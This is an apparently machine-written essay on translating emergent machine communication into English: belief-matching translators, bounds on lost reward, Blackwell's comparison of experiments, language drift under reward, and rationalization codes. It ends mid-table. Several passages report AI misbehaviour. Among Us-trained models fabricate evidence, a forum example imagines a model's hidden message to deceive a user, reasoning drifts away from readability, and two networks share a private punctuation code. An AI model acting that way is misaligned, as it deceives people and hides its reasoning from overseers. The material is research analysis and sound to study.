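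For the car, the functional content of "wait" depends on the stakes. If a right act earns 1 point and a wrong act earns nothing, the best fixed act is to go, which earns 0.75 on average. Waiting earns 1 in each of the four intersection cells, so the functional content of "wait" is that the car is in the intersection, the same as its informational content. Now suppose that crossing safely earns 10 points, waiting earns 0 and a collision loses 100. The best fixed act is then to wait, as a cautious driver who hears nothing would. Obeying "wait" never beats that baseline, so the word has no functional content. "Go" still means that the intersection is empty. Shea and colleagues say that a similar signal in one of their examples is best understood as the absence of a signal.

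Functional content can also make a coarse message count as false. In another example from Shea and colleagues, a sender has only two signals for three equally likely states and uses one of them for both $S_1$ and $S_2$. The receiver's response earns 7 points in $S_1$ and 4 in $S_2$, and the baseline is also 4. The functional content is therefore $S_1$ alone, so the signal should be false whenever the state is $S_2$, but Shea and colleagues do not list this example among their cases of false content. They acknowledge that their definition still has problems. The definition also doesn't answer the original question, because functional content is always about states, so even an order is treated as a kind of report.

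Chen notes that many natural languages mark the distinction, as English does in "the door is closed" and "close the door". In Chen's game, the sender sees two features of the world, the receiver sees a third, and each message has two parts. In the equilibria Chen focuses on, one part reports a feature, and the other shows whether that report is enough to act on or whether the receiver must combine it with what it sees. Among simulated pairs that learned to act optimally, about a third divided their messages this cleanly. Chen concedes that one could read the marker as just another report. The idea is still useful for translation, because English already has such a marker. "The car is in the intersection" and "wait" give the driver the same information about the cell, but a reader who sees only "wait" can expect that the reasons are missing.

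### When the instruction is the better translation

A short instruction may be what the listener needs. Huttegger gives the example of a doctor, who usually tells patients what to do to get healthy because they usually can't decide that themselves. California ground squirrels may do something similar. They seem to have separate alarm calls for aerial and ground predators, but sometimes give the aerial call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for an aerial predator that is still far away. Huttegger suggests interpreting the aerial call as an instruction for urgent cases, when deliberating could be fatal, and the ground call as a report for cases where there is time to think.

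The driver has so far reasoned perfectly, which hides this advantage. Suppose a driver in a hurry misjudges whether a cell belongs to the intersection 1 time in 20. The exact cell then leads to the right action 95% of the time, while "wait" and "go" still lead to it every time. The instruction would therefore score higher on outcomes, and the driver would prefer it too.

For Skyrms, a signal contains misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that isn't the actual one. By that standard, "wait" misinforms the driver every time, because it raises the probability of each of three wrong cells from 1/16 to 1/4. Shea and colleagues discuss a game in which a sender uses one signal for two states because that earns the sender 10 points instead of 2, while the receiver gets 8 instead of 10. Skyrms calls this deception, partly because of the misinformation. Shea and colleagues call it strategic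 withholding, because the receiver never takes an act that suits only a state that isn't the actual one. Their view fits the car better, since a driver who hears "wait" and gives each of the four cells a probability of 1/4 has vague beliefs but not mistaken ones.

The mistake comes when someone takes the instruction for a full report. Suppose an investigator reads the translated log after a near miss, sees "wait", and concludes that the car had located itself only as somewhere in the intersection, when it had actually sent its exact cell. Labelling "wait" as a recommendation and storing the original message next to it would prevent this error without giving the driver more to read. The 2-bit divergence for "wait" doesn't measure the investigator's mistake, because the 16 states leave out how precisely the car had located itself.

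## A driving game in which task completion hid a difference in understanding

The shapes game and the intersection grid are exercises on paper, but Andreas and colleagues also built a working translator and tested it on trained networks, using recordings of people who had played the same games. In one game, two players drive cars through fog too thick for them to see each other. The researchers compared two translators that turned a person's messages into the network's protocol, and the network completed 67% of its games with either one. But when the network had to pick which of two situations a person's message came from, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was right 61% of the time with one translator and 45% with the other.

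### How the belief-matching translator works

The translator needs estimates of how likely the network is to send a given message in each state, and how likely people are to use a given phrase there. The network's messages are lists of 64 numbers, and Andreas and colleagues added random noise to each one during training. The noise smooths the probabilities of the network's messages because nearby lists then count as nearly the same message. They also trained a second model to imitate the network's choice of message using only the network's current observation, without its memory of earlier steps. A similar model, trained on the recorded games, predicts which of a fixed set of words and phrases a person would use in a given state.

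From these probabilities, Bayes' rule gives a belief distribution $\beta(m, c)$ for a message $m$ in context $c$, and another, $\beta(w, c)$, for a phrase $w$. The quality measure is

$$q(m, w) = \sum_{s,c} p(s, c \mid m, w)\; D_{KL}\big(\beta(m, c) \,\|\, \beta(w, c)\big)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over contexts, so a lower value means a better translation. It does not include the listener's action or the reward.

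The games have too many states to sum over, so the researchers estimate $q$ by sampling. They draw a speaker state and a listener context, then draw distractors, which are other speaker states that could have occurred in the same context. For each state in this set, they look up the probability of the message and the probability of the phrase. They rescale each list of probabilities to sum to one, compute the divergence between the two lists, and average the results over many draws.

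Suppose one draw produces three states, with these probabilities of sending each message:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's message | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "going north" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "OK" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After rescaling, "going north" gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the same values as the message, so the divergence is zero. "OK" gives one third for each state and a divergence of 0.66 bits. The translator computes $q$ for every phrase in its inventory and picks the phrase with the lowest value. In an illustration from Andreas and colleagues' slides, "I'm done" scores 0.2, "going north" 0.5, "crossing the intersection" 2.3 and "after you" 9.7, so the translator picks "I'm done". The same procedure can translate a person's phrase into the closest network message.

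The rival translator, which the paper calls "direct", uses the criterion of conventional machine translation. It picks the phrase with the highest $p(w \mid m)$, the one people use most often in the states where the network sends $m$. In the example, people say "OK" 50% of the time in those states and "going north" 33% of the time. The direct translator therefore picks "OK", which gives the listener no information about the car. In a similar case from the slides, the network's message describes a move from one cell to another, and the co-occurring human phrase is "in the intersection".

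Belief matching can also find a phrase that few people use. Some drivers might report absolute positions and others relative ones, and the network may do what only a minority of people do. Andreas and colleagues prove that if the groups use different phrases and one group's phrases match the network's beliefs exactly, the translator will use only that group's phrases, however uncommon they are.

The method can miss differences in intention because the beliefs it uses concern only what the speaker observed. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a forum post about language models that reason in vectors, gives the example of a model asked to write secure code. One internal message might mean that the model will do so faithfully, and another that it will deceive the user while doing so. Both messages arise from the same request, so a translator that recovers only the request would treat them alike. Including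 intentions in the speaker state would distinguish them, but that would require data on what the model intended.

### Colours, birds and cars

The researchers tested the translators on three games. In the first two, both players see a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs. The speaker knows which one is the target, and the listener has to pick it. The third is the driving game. Most of the scores for human listeners come from a model that rates how well a sentence fits a state based on the sentence's words, ignoring their order. This model made the same choice as real people 83% of the time for colours and 77% for both birds and driving.

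Andreas and colleagues recorded 382 driving games between pairs of online workers, with more than 2,000 messages, and held out 100 games for testing. The workers drove on five road layouts, each on an 8-by-8 grid. At each step they could go forward, go back, turn left, turn right or wait. Messages could be up to three words long.

In the state-guessing test, the listener receives a translated message and two possible speaker states, and has to say which state the message came from. The colour and bird games have the same form. The listener earns the reward exactly when it names the right target, so the outcome score equals the accuracy of its best guess. This agreement doesn't guarantee accurate wording. For example, "large bird" picks out the right photograph whenever the other bird is smaller, even if the target isn't large by ordinary standards.

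The table gives the share of correct guesses. A translator that picks messages at random scores 0.50 everywhere.

| Speaker and listener | Translator | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network to network | none | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person to model listener | none | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Network to model listener | direct | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Network to model listener | belief-matching | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
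| Person to network | direct | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Person to network | belief-matching | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Belief matching did best in every comparison. For colours, the model listener did slightly better with translated network messages than with people's own words (0.86 against 0.83). Andreas and colleagues suggest that the network had found a better strategy for describing colours than the people in the data, and that the translation preserved it.

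Driving is the only game in which the listener does something other than identify the speaker's state, so it needed a separate test of behaviour. The network drove one car, and the researchers replayed a human player's recorded moves and messages for the other, regardless of what the network sent back. The translator turned the human's messages into the network's protocol.

| Players | Translator | Average reward | Games completed |
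|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks | none | 1.93 | 71% |
| Two people | none | not reported | 77% |
| Network and recorded person | random | 1.35 | 64% |
| Network and recorded person | direct | 1.49 | 67% |
| Network and recorded person | belief-matching | 1.54 | 67% |

The direct and belief-matching translators look equally good if we judge them only by completed games. They differ slightly in average reward, by 0.05, and by 16 points on the listener's guesses.

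### Why the completion rate barely moved

A translator that picked messages at random completed 64% of its games, and two networks with a shared protocol completed 71%, so better messages could add only about seven points. This comparison is loose, because two networks can react to each other and a recording can't. Many games probably depend more on ordinary driving, or on whether the two routes happen to cross, than on what the players tell each other. The reward left more room for improvement, rising from 1.35 with random messages to 1.93 with a shared protocol. Belief matching recovered about a third of that difference and the direct translator about a quarter.

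The paper gives no margins of error, but it's possible to estimate them. If the researchers ran each of the 100 held-out games once, chance would move a completion rate by about five points, so even the random translator's 64% isn't clearly worse than 67%. Those games contain roughly 500 messages. If each message produced one guess, chance would move the guessing accuracy by about two points, so a 16-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. It's harder to tell whether the direct translator, at 45%, was really worse than random guessing or merely no better.

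The experiment shows that the completion rate can fail to distinguish a translator that conveys the speaker's state from one that doesn't. It doesn't show that rewarding success makes translations false or vague, because the direct translator never received a reward for a completed game. It chose phrases by how often they co-occurred with messages. To test the effect of rewarding success, the experiment would have needed a translator trained to get the listener to drive well, like the action-matching one in the shapes game.

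The behaviour test also covered only translation from human language into the machine protocol. Someone trying to understand a network needs the opposite direction, for which the paper reports belief scores (0.57 against 0.45) but no reward or completion rate. Both scores depend on the model listener, whose driving choices differ from those of real people 23% of the time. If those differences were random, the 12-point gap would shrink to between 6 and 7 points for real people, although it could be larger if the model was usually the one in error.

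Belief matching also did not make the network's driving messages easy to understand. The model listener guessed correctly 57% of the time with translated messages and 77% of the time with messages people had written for each other. The translator picks the closest phrase in its inventory, which may still be a poor match.

### How much reward a belief error can cost

Andreas and colleagues prove that a translator that ignores rewards can't do very badly on the task if its belief error is small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the listener always takes the action that looks best given its beliefs. If the divergence between the original and the translated beliefs is at most $D$, the translation lowers the listener's expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

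The proof is short. In a given context, let $P$ be the beliefs that the original message supports and $Q$ those that the translation produces. Let $a$ be the best action under $P$ and $a'$ the best action under $Q$. The total variation distance $\delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. For any fixed action, switching between $P$ and $Q$ changes the expected reward by at most $\delta$, so

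$$E_P[r(a)] \;\le\; E_Q[r(a)] + \delta \;\le\; E_Q[r(a')] + \delta \;\le\; E_P[r(a')] + 2\delta$$

The middle step holds because $a'$ is at least as good as $a$ under $Q$. The listener therefore loses at most $2\delta$ by acting on the translation. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives $\delta \le \sqrt{D/2}$, so the loss is at most $\sqrt{2D}$. The proof extends this bound to many contexts by using the fact that an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average.

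Here $D$ is in nats. A divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.2, or a fifth of the range of possible rewards. At 0.5 the limit reaches 1, the whole range, which the loss can't exceed anyway. Translating "hexagon" as "many" has a divergence of 0.69, so the bound puts no useful limit on the loss from that translation.

The bound is nearly exact for small errors. Suppose one lantern makes a land attack 60% likely, but the translation leads the farmer to think land and sea attacks are equally likely, and he breaks the tie by guarding the coastal road. He is then right 40% of the time instead of 60%, a loss of 0.2. The divergence is 0.0201 nats, which gives a bound of 0.2007.

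For large errors, the hexagon is as bad as it looks. A listener who pulls "small" after "many" loses the entire point. That can happen only if the listener gives at least half its probability to states that the original message ruled out, which requires a divergence of at least 0.69 nats. The hexagon's divergence is exactly this minimum.

The bound grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards. If a safe crossing earns 10 points and a collision loses 100, the range is 110 points, and a divergence of 0.02 could reduce the score by up to 22 points. The theorem covers only a single message followed by a single action, so it doesn't apply directly to the driving game, where players exchange messages over many steps. Andreas and colleagues present it as a source of intuition about idealised games.

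The published proof also needs a repair, because $q$ weights each context by how well both the message and the phrase fit there. Suppose a network's message means "at the north exit" on two equally common maps, and the translator renders it as "at the bridge". The bridge is at the north exit on the first map and at the south exit on the second. The listener sees the map and has to name the exit. On the second map, the phrase leads the listener to name the wrong exit. But no state there fits both the message and the phrase, so $q$ gives that map no weight and the translation gets a perfect score.

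The problem remains even if we allow for occasional slips. If the network and the people each use the wrong expression one time in a hundred, $q$ is 0.089 nats and the bound on the loss is 0.42, but the actual loss is 0.49. Weighting contexts by the original message alone fixes this. The proof then works, and "at the bridge" correctly gets a bad score. This weighting also fits the paper's own description of $q$, which refers to "contexts where *z* is likely to be used", where *z* is the original message.

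### From one task to every task

The bound guarantees that a small belief error causes only a small loss of reward, but a perfect outcome score on a single task does not limit the belief error. For example, "few" leads to the correct lever for the hexagon despite an infinite divergence, and "wait" stops the driver at the right times but leaves four cells open.

The guarantee does hold in both directions if the listener has to do well on every possible task. If $P$ and $Q$ differ, some event is more likely under $P$ than under $Q$. One possible task is to choose between a fixed payment, set between those two probabilities, and a bet that pays 1 if the event is true. A listener with beliefs $P$ takes the bet, while a listener with beliefs $Q$ takes the payment.

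In the intersection example, the car's own message might mean that it is in cell 7, while a listener who hears "wait" gives that cell a probability of one quarter. If listeners can choose between 0.5 for certain and a bet that pays 1 only if the car is in cell 7, someone who heard the original message takes the bet and earns 1, while someone who heard only "wait" takes the 0.5. Gains on other messages can't make up for such losses, because no listener can do better on average than one who acts on the beliefs the original message supports. A translation therefore serves every task as well as the original only if it always produces the same beliefs.

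The bet also shows how large the loss from a belief error can be. If the bet is on the event where $P$ and $Q$ differ most, and its price is just above the probability that $Q$ gives that event, the listener loses almost $\delta$. The proof of the bound showed that the loss never exceeds $2\delta$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. So the total variation distance between the two sets of beliefs is within a factor of two of the largest loss the translation can cause on any such task.

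Researchers can't test a translation on every task, but they can test it in more than one situation. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), which builds on the translation work, compares network messages with human descriptions by what they pick out in both the original game and other possible games. A small project, UniReps' *Neural Babel*, shows how testing only one situation can mislead. A speaker network described which of five objects a rule selected, such as "red and circle", and a listener network picked out the right objects with 99.6% accuracy. A translator then tried to state the rule in words. It gave the exact rule 38% of the time, but 43% of its answers selected the right objects.

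About one in eight of the translations that selected the right objects stated a different rule from the one the speaker was given. Some of these may only have reordered the same words. Others probably selected the right objects by luck. For example, "red" and "red or triangle" select the same objects whenever every triangle in view is red, but they would select different objects if a blue triangle were added.

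A single task can also penalise every error in belief if it asks the listener for its probabilities and scores them. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, defines a proper loss as a scoring rule under which people minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they hold. One example is the logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true state. Under that rule, when the original message supports $P$, the expected penalty for reporting $Q$ is exactly $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ higher than for reporting $P$. The belief score used for translations is therefore also an outcome score, for a task in which the listener's action is to report its beliefs.

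Any other task can be put in the same form by having the listener report its beliefs, having someone else take the best action for those beliefs, and penalizing the listener according to the result. Van Rooyen shows that this construction always yields a proper loss. In the lever game, though, it gives the same penalty to all beliefs that lead to the same lever, so a false report can carry no extra penalty. The logarithmic rule gives every wrong belief a worse expected score than the right one. The driving experiment's test is between these two, because it recorded which of two states the listener picked but not how sure the listener was.

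### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The statistician David Blackwell studied the comparison across all tasks in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He defined an experiment as a probability distribution over results for each state of the world. A code is an experiment in this sense, because it gives a distribution over messages for each speaker state. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person who sees its results can do at least as well as a person who sees the other's. Blackwell took this idea from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

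He related it to a second condition that doesn't involve decisions. One experiment is sufficient for another if someone can apply a fixed, possibly random rule to the first experiment's result and reproduce the second's results with the right probabilities in every state. For example, someone who knows the car's cell can work out whether to say "wait" or "go", but no rule can recover the exact cell from "wait".

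Blackwell proved in 1951 that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, and that the reverse holds when there are only two states. He left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the general equivalence and extended it to experiments with infinitely many possible results. He also studied comparisons limited to decisions with a fixed number of options. These comparisons are weaker in general, so one code can do at least as well as another in every yes-or-no decision and still do worse when listeners have more options.

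The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) arrived at the same ordering by starting from beliefs instead of actions. He asked when one experiment is at least as good as another under every proper scoring rule, and traced the answer to Blackwell's 1953 paper. Comparing codes on all tasks therefore gives the same ordering as comparing them on all proper belief scores.

A translator that sees only the message applies a fixed rule to it, so by Blackwell's theorem the translation can never be more informative than the original. But two translations of the same code may have no ranking. In the shapes game, nobody can compute either translator's output from the other's, so each must do better on some task, even for listeners who know how the translator uses its words. One does better in the size game and the other in the sides game.

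But Blackwell's comparison assumes that the listener knows the code, so it ranks the translator that swaps "land" and "sea" equal to the lanterns. The theorem can therefore measure what a coarse translation has lost, but detecting a false translation requires a belief score based on the listener's convention.

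## English that drifted when only the German translation was rewarded

Neither translator in the driving experiment learned from completed games, but *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) tested directly what rewarding success does to a translation. One network translated French sentences into English, and a second translated that English into German. The researchers then trained both only on the quality of the German. The German improved by about 8 points on a standard scale, while the English got worse by about 15. For a picture of a child sitting on a rock, the first network wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second turned this into a perfect German caption. Researchers call such changes language drift.

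### How the game works

Both networks had already learned from human translations of TED talks, so the first one started out writing recognisable English. The game used 30,000 photographs with captions in French, English and German. The researchers kept the English captions out of the networks' training and used them to check the first network's output.

The first network's reward for an English sentence was $R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English})$, the log probability that the second network gave to the human German caption after reading that sentence. To learn from this reward, the first network used a policy gradient, a method that needs only a score for each attempt and no correct example. The network samples a sentence, compares its reward with an estimate $\bar{R}$ of the reward it could expect, and adjusts its weights to increase

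$$(R - \bar{R}) \log p(\text{English} \mid \text{French})$$

Training made sentences more likely if they did better than expected and less likely if they did worse. Meanwhile, the second network trained on the correct German captions and kept adapting to whatever English it received, so a wrong English word didn't lower the reward once the second network had learned what it stood for.

The English also tended to become very long, because the first network was not rewarded for stopping and often repeated the same word. Lee and colleagues therefore capped each English sentence at the length of its French source. Without the cap, repetition alone would have lowered the English score.

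That score is BLEU, which measures how much the wording of a translation overlaps with a human reference. It finds the proportions $p_1$ to $p_4$ of the translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and combines them:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times b \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor $b$ is below 1 if the translation is shorter than the reference. A small calculation shows that BLEU is not a belief score. The human caption for one photograph is "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table".

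| Translation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table" | 39.6 |
| "an old woman in a black jacket looking on the table" | 34.5 |
| "a old man in a jacket looking on the table" | 27.5 |

The first and third sentences come from networks in the experiment (without their final punctuation), and the second changes one word of the first. The false sentence scores higher than the one that only leaves out the colour. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such accidents partly average out. Even then, a fall in BLEU shows only that the wording has moved away from the reference, and someone has to read the sentences to find out whether the meaning has changed.

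### What the German gained and the English lost

The table gives BLEU scores for both languages. The ranges cover four versions of the fluency constraint.

| Training on the game | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, link to images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, fluency constraint | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
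| Both, fluency constraint and link to images | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

About 6 points of the 8-point improvement in German required no change to the English, because the second network could gain them just by adapting to captions. Training the first network as well raised the German score by another 2.1 points and lowered the English score by 14.8.

Every constrained version beat the unconstrained one in both languages, so better German did not require the drift. Some of this advantage may come from image captions, because several of the fluency models were trained on them and could pass that style on to the first network. But a fluency model trained only on Wikipedia articles still raised the German score by 2.4 points. More likely, many codes fit the reward equally well, and staying near English made a good one easier to find. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that the constraints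 narrow the search to a more stable set of languages.

For the man in the black jacket, the unconstrained network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by several more copies of "table". The second network translated this into German as an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. "Teaching" had apparently come to stand for a man, and the English no longer mentioned a jacket, so the second network had to guess the garment.

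"Punk" was a more regular substitution. One network used it in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English had "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. For a toddler eating a snack at a table, it wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline", which is false in ordinary English. The second network treated "punk" as part of a private code, and its German described a child sitting at a table, correctly, but reading a book instead of eating.

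### Fluent English can still be wrong

The fluency constraint adds a second term to the reward, the log probability that a separate language model gives to the English sentence. This model does not receive the French, so it scores any likely English sentence highly, regardless of the caption. Lee and colleagues give the example of a message about two elephants and a lion, for which "Democracy is a political system" would satisfy the constraint.

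They also measured how often the first network produced the words in the human English, this time on the TED talks.

| Constraint | Determiners, such as "the" | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| Fluency | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| Fluency and images | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

The fluency constraint brought back grammatical words but hardly any nouns or verbs, and it made the adjectives worse. In the jacket example, the network trained for fluency left out "black", and so did the German translation. The network also wrote "a player of white and red talking to a coach" about a footballer in white and red, and the German translation mentions only the white.

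Lee and colleagues linked the English to images with another network, trained to match photographs with human captions. It scored how well the English sentence fitted the photograph that the French caption described. Adding this score to the fluency constraint improved the English by 1.1 to 2.0 points. The German improved by only 0.2 points with two of the four fluency models, 0.4 with the third and 1.0 with the Wikipedia one. Someone who looked only at the German would have had little reason to prefer the version with images. The English gains are also modest compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points, but the difference was significant for all four fluency models in a paired test on individual sentences.

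The image score is also a kind of outcome score, since choosing the right photograph is a task. Unlike the German reward, it comes from a network that never adapts to the translator, so "punk" keeps its ordinary meaning and fits a photograph of a toddler badly. Lee and colleagues saw swaps like "punk" less often with the fluency constraint and not at all after they added the images. The images can only check what a photograph can show, and without the fluency constraint they raised the English score by less than 2 points.

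### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, reduced drift in the same game without using images or a separate fluency model. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Copy both networks. The copies are the teacher, and the originals are the student.
2. Train the teacher on the German for 4,000 steps, during which its English may start to drift.
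3. Have the teacher translate French captions into English, and train the student's first network to imitate these translations for only 200 steps.
4. Train the student's second network on the German for 300 steps, so that it adapts to the student's English. Then start again from this student.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner with little exposure picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones, so a short imitation phase should filter out much of the drift. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable under a language model than the teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the rounds and continued with ordinary training, the English quickly got worse while the German kept improving. This happened whether they stopped after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, so the method restrains the pressure to drift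 without removing it.

The table also includes a test of meaning, in which an image network uses the English to pick one of 20 photographs. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Method | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the game | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
| No constraint | 14.50 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Length cap only | 23.41 | 26.94 | 18.9% |
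| Human translations mixed in, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Human translations mixed in, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Lu and colleagues passed the error in the German back through the English words to the first network instead of using a policy gradient, but the English still drifted. The length cap alone recovered 9 of the 15 points the English had lost, so much of the damage was padding.

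Seeded iterated learning kept the English score at its starting level and achieved the highest German score in the table. The main alternative was to keep training on human translations during the game. Giving those translations a high weight improved the English slightly but left the German 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning. A moderate weight reduced the gap to 0.9 points and gave the best score on photographs.

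Seeded iterated learning kept the English at its starting level, but this also preserved many of its faults. The language model assigned the new English a higher probability than the original, but the image network was no better at finding the right photograph. The translation network wrote "a woman playing a piece on his violin", and it described a man climbing a rock wall in a harness as "a man that the datawall of the datad". Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of sentences. People who saw the French preferred the new English to the original 60% of the time, while people who saw only the English preferred it 41% of the time. Both preferences could be due to chance.

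### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues divide language drift into three kinds, each with its own test. In structural drift, the speaker loses fluency, as in "it is camping camping". A general language model can detect this because it gives such sentences a very low probability. In semantic drift, the sentence's literal meaning no longer fits what it describes. One of their speakers wrote "the tent is in the tree" because it had started using "tree" to mean the ground. An image-captioning model can detect this because it gives the sentence a low probability for that image.

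Pragmatic drift, as in the "Mike has a hat" example, can occur even when every sentence is fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues isolated it by restricting the speaker to captions that people had written for the target image. They then varied which parts of the two agents could learn.

| Parts that learned from the game, besides the listener's language | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
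| Speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| The same, plus the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| The same, plus both agents' vision | 96% | 88% |

As more parts learned, the trained listener's accuracy rose by 8 points and people's accuracy fell by 4. The speaker and listener had given the captions extra meanings that people couldn't know. All of these captions would pass a test of whether they are fluent and true of their images. Lazaridou and colleagues instead measured the gap in accuracy between the trained listener and people.

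One remedy is to reward the speaker through a listener that cannot adapt. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions, then froze it. This raised people's accuracy from 81% to 86% with one speaker but made almost no difference with their best speaker (87% against 86%). *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a study of communicative success as a training signal, also concludes that a fixed listener largely prevents changes in meaning, but notes that the speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's quirks.

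### Do today's language models drift too?

The networks of 2019 and 2020 were tiny by current standards and wrote poor English to begin with. Recent experiments have found all three kinds of drift even in much larger models when nothing constrains the wording.

The closest parallel is *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models to play a version of Among Us, a game in which crewmates must work out which player is secretly killing them. After each message, the speaker's reward was the change in the total probability that the living crewmates gave to the true killer. The crewmates won twice as often as those trained only on the game's own rewards. They also sometimes lied, and Sarkar and colleagues write that the crewmates "often simply make up evidence"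 to get the right player ejected.

This reward measures only beliefs about who the killer is. Suppose a crewmate falsely reports seeing the killer leave the room where the body was. If the others believe the report, they become more accurate about who the killer is and less accurate about who was where, but only the first change affects the reward.

The messages drifted in form as well. Training penalized the models for departing from the original model's word choices, and when this penalty was too weak, they soon produced random strings. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke, the killer. This strategy worked nearly perfectly until the killer could adapt. Keeping one crewmate frozen, much like the fixed listener in the image games, solved the problem.

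Similar drift can occur when a model writes only for itself. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that reason in text before answering and are rewarded only for the final answer. They trained three small models on school mathematics, then asked other models to guess the answer from parts of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after this training than after training on written solutions, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was practically no difference.

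Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already produce the right answer about 61% of the time, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, so it had less to learn. Three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for a general rule. But separately trained copies of Llama or Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning, which suggests that each copy had drifted differently.

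They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem doesn't show whether keeping the reasoning readable lowers performance, because their definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that always answered correctly would count as having drifted without limit, even if it wrote its reasoning in perfect English. In the translation game, at least, the constraints on the English improved the German.

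A reward can also change the form of a sentence without making it false. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, trained a small model to describe events in English when a longer and a shorter wording were both correct, for example with or without an optional "that". When only correctness counted, both forms earned the same reward, so chance determined how often each run used the shorter one, anywhere from never to always. With any penalty on length, the runs almost always used the shorter form, unless a further penalty kept the model close to its original wording.

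An intermediate translation can also improve, rather than drift, when only the final output is rewarded. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) had a model translate English into another language and back, and rewarded only the final English. The intermediate translations improved in all six languages tested. On a measure of character overlap, the smaller of their two models rose from 24.4 to 28.1 for Central Aymara and from 18.0 to 22.5 for Dyula. The intermediate translations also became more fluent in five of the six languages.

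Several differences from the French–English–German game could explain this. The model had already learned to translate more than 200 languages, and a penalty kept it close to its original word choices. The same network handled both directions, and the reward seems to have applied only to the return translation. If so, the model was not directly rewarded for putting a useful code in the intermediate translation.

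The choice of reward also mattered. When Attia and Fikri scored the returned English with BLEURT, a neural network trained to judge translations, the model learned to get high scores while the middle translation collapsed. *Translation with Thought* (2026), a study of translation models that reason before they answer, found a similar problem when the reward was a learned measure of meaning. The models produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source, and adding BLEU to the reward stopped this.

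Training can also make messages better for people if the reward reflects how people understand them. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained speaker models to describe objects, using artificial listeners that predicted where a person would look as the description unfolded. People then found the right object 80.0% of the time, up from 75.2%, and the average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0.

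## Explanations that give away the answer through irrelevant words

A private code can also form when people are supposed to read the words as an explanation. In a common text-classification design, introduced by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola in 2016, one network (the selector) reads a whole review and picks out a few words. A second network (the predictor) then classifies the review as positive or negative from those words alone. People read the selected words as the reasons for the verdict. The two networks train together and are both rewarded for the predictor's accuracy, which is an outcome score. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the pair can earn the full reward with meaningless selections. For example, the selector can pick a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one, and the predictor learns this convention,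 just as the German-writing network learned what "punk" stood for.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's unique advantage as its guarantee that unselected words can't influence the predictor. But the guarantee doesn't cover the selector. With the punctuation code, the selector classifies the whole review and passes the verdict to the predictor, so the unselected words determine the prediction.

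### A code made of punctuation

Suppose each beer review either praises or criticises one feature of the beer, its colour or its head (the foam), and all four combinations are equally common. Every review contains at least one comma and one full stop. An honest selector picks the phrase that decides the verdict, such as "huge tan head". The table compares it with a selector that uses the punctuation code. The last column gives the share of correct guesses about whether the verdict depended on the colour or the head.

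| Selected text | Reader | Right verdict | Right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
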